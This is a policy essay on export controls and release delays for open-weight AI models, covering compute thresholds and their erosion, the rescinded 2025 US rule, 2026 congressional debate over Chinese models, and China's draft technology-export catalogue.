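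How much a developer loses by delaying a release depends on why it publishes. A company that sells access to a closed model may lose little by releasing the weights after six months, since it may have replaced the model by then. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for only four months. A company that publishes weights to attract users loses much more, because a better open model may already be available. Amazon's Ergo trailed a public Chinese model on the day it came out, and a longer delay would probably have widened the gap.

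Some developers have tried staged access. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 over about nine months, from a small version to the full model. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic was worried about the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws (Shivam, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, 2026). Participants could use the model while attackers had no access, so part of the preparation time D could pass before any wider release.

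Sharing weights with a limited group is riskier than letting the group use a hosted model. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI writes that authorities might still be able to stop the weights from spreading further if only a few people had them. But it would be extremely hard to check that nobody had made another copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

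### Why fixed compute thresholds go out of date

Barnett considers how governments could restrain AI development if they decided it had become too dangerous. In the arrangement he examines, states prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute, gather large clusters of AI chips in monitored data centres, and inspect one another for compliance. Small clusters are not monitored.

As algorithms improve, a developer can reach a dangerous capability with a training run below the compute threshold, so governments have to keep lowering the threshold. Eventually, a small unmonitored cluster is enough. Barnett argues that controls on computing power would probably fail once, for example, a single consumer graphics chip is enough.

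How soon that happens depends on r, for which he cites a range of 3 to 60. Suppose a government chooses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP because models trained with that much compute have just become dangerous. Training one would take about 52,000 Nvidia H800 chips 90 days at the speed assumed earlier, a quarter of their maximum. The table shows what an equally capable model would need later.

| r | Compute after 1 year | Compute after 3 years | Hardware needed after 3 years |
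|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,900 chips for 90 days |
| 10 | 10^25 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 52 chips for 90 days |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 1 chip for 22 days |

The lower rows probably exaggerate the danger, because some methods save less compute in small training runs than in large ones, and an r of 60 is unlikely to last for three years. But even at r = 3, a threshold left unchanged for three years misses dangerous models that need only a twenty-seventh as much compute as the first one. A fixed threshold also covers more of the leading developers' models each year, because their training runs keep growing, and the models it misses increasingly come from developers with less compute.

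Barnett concludes that governments would probably also have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. He thinks such restrictions would be hard to enforce because researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Discoveries already made are almost impossible to reverse.

### The rise and fall of classification 4E091

The 2025 rule was the first American export control to use a training-compute threshold for model weights. It added entry 4E091 to the export control list, covering closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Exporting such weights from the United States required a licence for every destination, and for most destinations officials would refuse by default. But companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories could receive the weights without a licence if they stored them securely and kept them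 out of China and other restricted countries.

The control also applied to weights that foreign developers produced with chips subject to American export rules. It did not restrict customers who used a model over the internet without receiving its weights.

The Bureau of Industry and Security called training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and promised to consider any better measures that appeared. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because smaller models were already stored around the world and foreign suppliers offered similar ones. Government experts expected the next generation of models, at about 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. The official count included fine-tuning and other later training but excluded collecting and preparing data. A developer that improved its data could therefore reach a given capability with a lower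 count.

The threshold could have become outdated within months. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, might already have fallen below it, with a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The US AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights. Others could train them further without losing the exemption, as long as the extra training stayed below a set limit. The rule's security conditions for approved data centres also did not apply to the "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code" (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025, in the AGORA database of AI laws).

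Closed models weaker than the best open model were also exempt. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes the effect as a scale that floats upwards as developers publish better models. The adjustment could only loosen the control, so models below 10^26 operations stayed outside it even if they became dangerous as algorithms improved.

The rule described this adjustment in two ways that could give different results. The preamble used a capability test, exempting closed models "less powerful" than the best open one. A note to the classification used a compute test, exempting models trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model. For example, xAI's inefficiently trained Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but by early 2026 Moonshot's much smaller K2.5 had passed it on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The capability test would have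 exempted Grok 4, but the compute test would not, because matching K2.5 takes far less compute than Grok 4 used. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to match a given model, so the threshold in the compute test could fall unless open models improved fast enough.

Exporters never had to comply with the classification. On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

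### Washington's debate in 2026

The US government soon began controlling models again, but not by their training compute. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The directive went further than the 2025 rule, which had not restricted hosted access.

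Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are one possible chokepoint, because anyone who downloads a large model needs them to run it. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, members of both parties criticised the administration's handling of chip sales to China and sought stricter controls in the year-end defence bill. Such controls would delay rivals' training of an equal model, but would not stop anyone from downloading a published one.

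Much of the argument in Congress was about Americans' use of Chinese models. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Some people expected the government to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations, because of allegations that they had distilled American models. It had not done so by mid-October (CTB with Zhou Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, 2026). Anthropic took its own technical measures, such as preventing users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning. If such defences work, they lower the r that followers can achieve.

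On November 20 the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. They found that American companies already use these models widely and that no American open model competes at the price and performance customers want. They also said that China publishes the models as a strategy to make other countries dependent, and that it has begun to make money from doing so. The committees compared the models' spread to that of telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked.

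Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes a report with 12 recommendations, including banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The investigation looked at Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and Anysphere, which built the main model for its Cursor programming tool on one from Moonshot. Companies like these benefit from repeated releases and would be affected if the releases stopped.

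The committees also want to build an American alternative, which could conflict with the wish to keep rivals behind. To win users over, American developers would have to keep publishing models at least as attractive as the Chinese ones. Models that were only cheaper or more secure would give rivals no head start in capability, but a clearly more capable model would give them one until someone else published an equal. Given the lags measured in recent years, each head start would probably last months, and the gain would probably be permanent if American developers kept releasing better models.

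Any law requiring a licence to publish weights would also raise a constitutional question. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and argues that a licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

### Beijing's draft export controls

China proposed restrictions in October 2026. A draft revision of its catalogue of controlled technologies covers 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. It includes core technologies behind models trained on important Chinese data and models that meet certain technical criteria. The criteria Shivam lists are training compute of 10^26 FLOP, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's ten best models on relevant leaderboards. The public could comment on the draft until November 15.

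These criteria would age differently. The compute threshold has the same weakness as 4E091. Kimi K3, at an estimated 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, falls well below it, although its 2.8 trillion parameters exceed the size limit. A new model like K3 would therefore need a licence if meeting one criterion were enough, but not if a model had to meet all of them. A ranking needs no updating, because it moves with the frontier. If officials applied it on the day of export, a model could be exported without a licence once ten better ones existed. The restriction would then work like a delayed release, with the length of the delay depending on how quickly competitors produced better models.

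The draft might change little in practice. Weights that are already public would reportedly be exempt, and the Ministry of Commerce told the South China Morning Post that open-source technologies would get immediate clearance once developers filed paperwork. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thought it unclear what this meant, and warned that the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and foreign cloud companies. Any real delay would also give each new American open model a longer head start over rivals that rely on Chinese weights.

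### Is it still worth restricting weights?

The argument that depreciation makes restrictions pointless is strongest for older models. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected foreign developers to keep supplying increasingly powerful models, which would make controls on general-purpose models behind the frontier "ineffective." Scharre similarly argued that falling training costs limit export controls to delaying the spread of a capability, although he expected the delay to last years. Neither concluded that protecting the newest models was useless.

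The Bureau of Industry and Security defended controls at the frontier on the grounds that they would make advanced models spread in stages. Governments and developers could then study the risks of each generation and prepare safeguards before its weights spread around the world. Pilz and colleagues likewise want society to use the time before a dangerous capability spreads, and Anthropic acted on similar reasoning when it limited access to Mythos Preview. On this view, a fast decline in replacement compute makes the first months most worth protecting, because secrecy makes a large difference only then.

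The two positions are compatible because depreciation limits how long a restriction can work but doesn't reduce the value of each month of protection. If the best-equipped rival will have an equal model in 11 months, keeping the weights secret beyond that point still denies researchers and users access to them but no longer holds that rival back. The restriction may still keep the model from small groups that could never afford to train it, but only until someone else publishes an equal one.

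Barnett is stricter and thinks governments should prevent anyone from training a model that could cause a catastrophe or help build another model that could. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but it can run on only a few. Once such a model exists, nobody can reliably prove that every copy is gone. He also sees no clear warning sign that governments could wait for, so he recommends tracking chips and keeping their production concentrated before anyone knows whether restrictions will be necessary.
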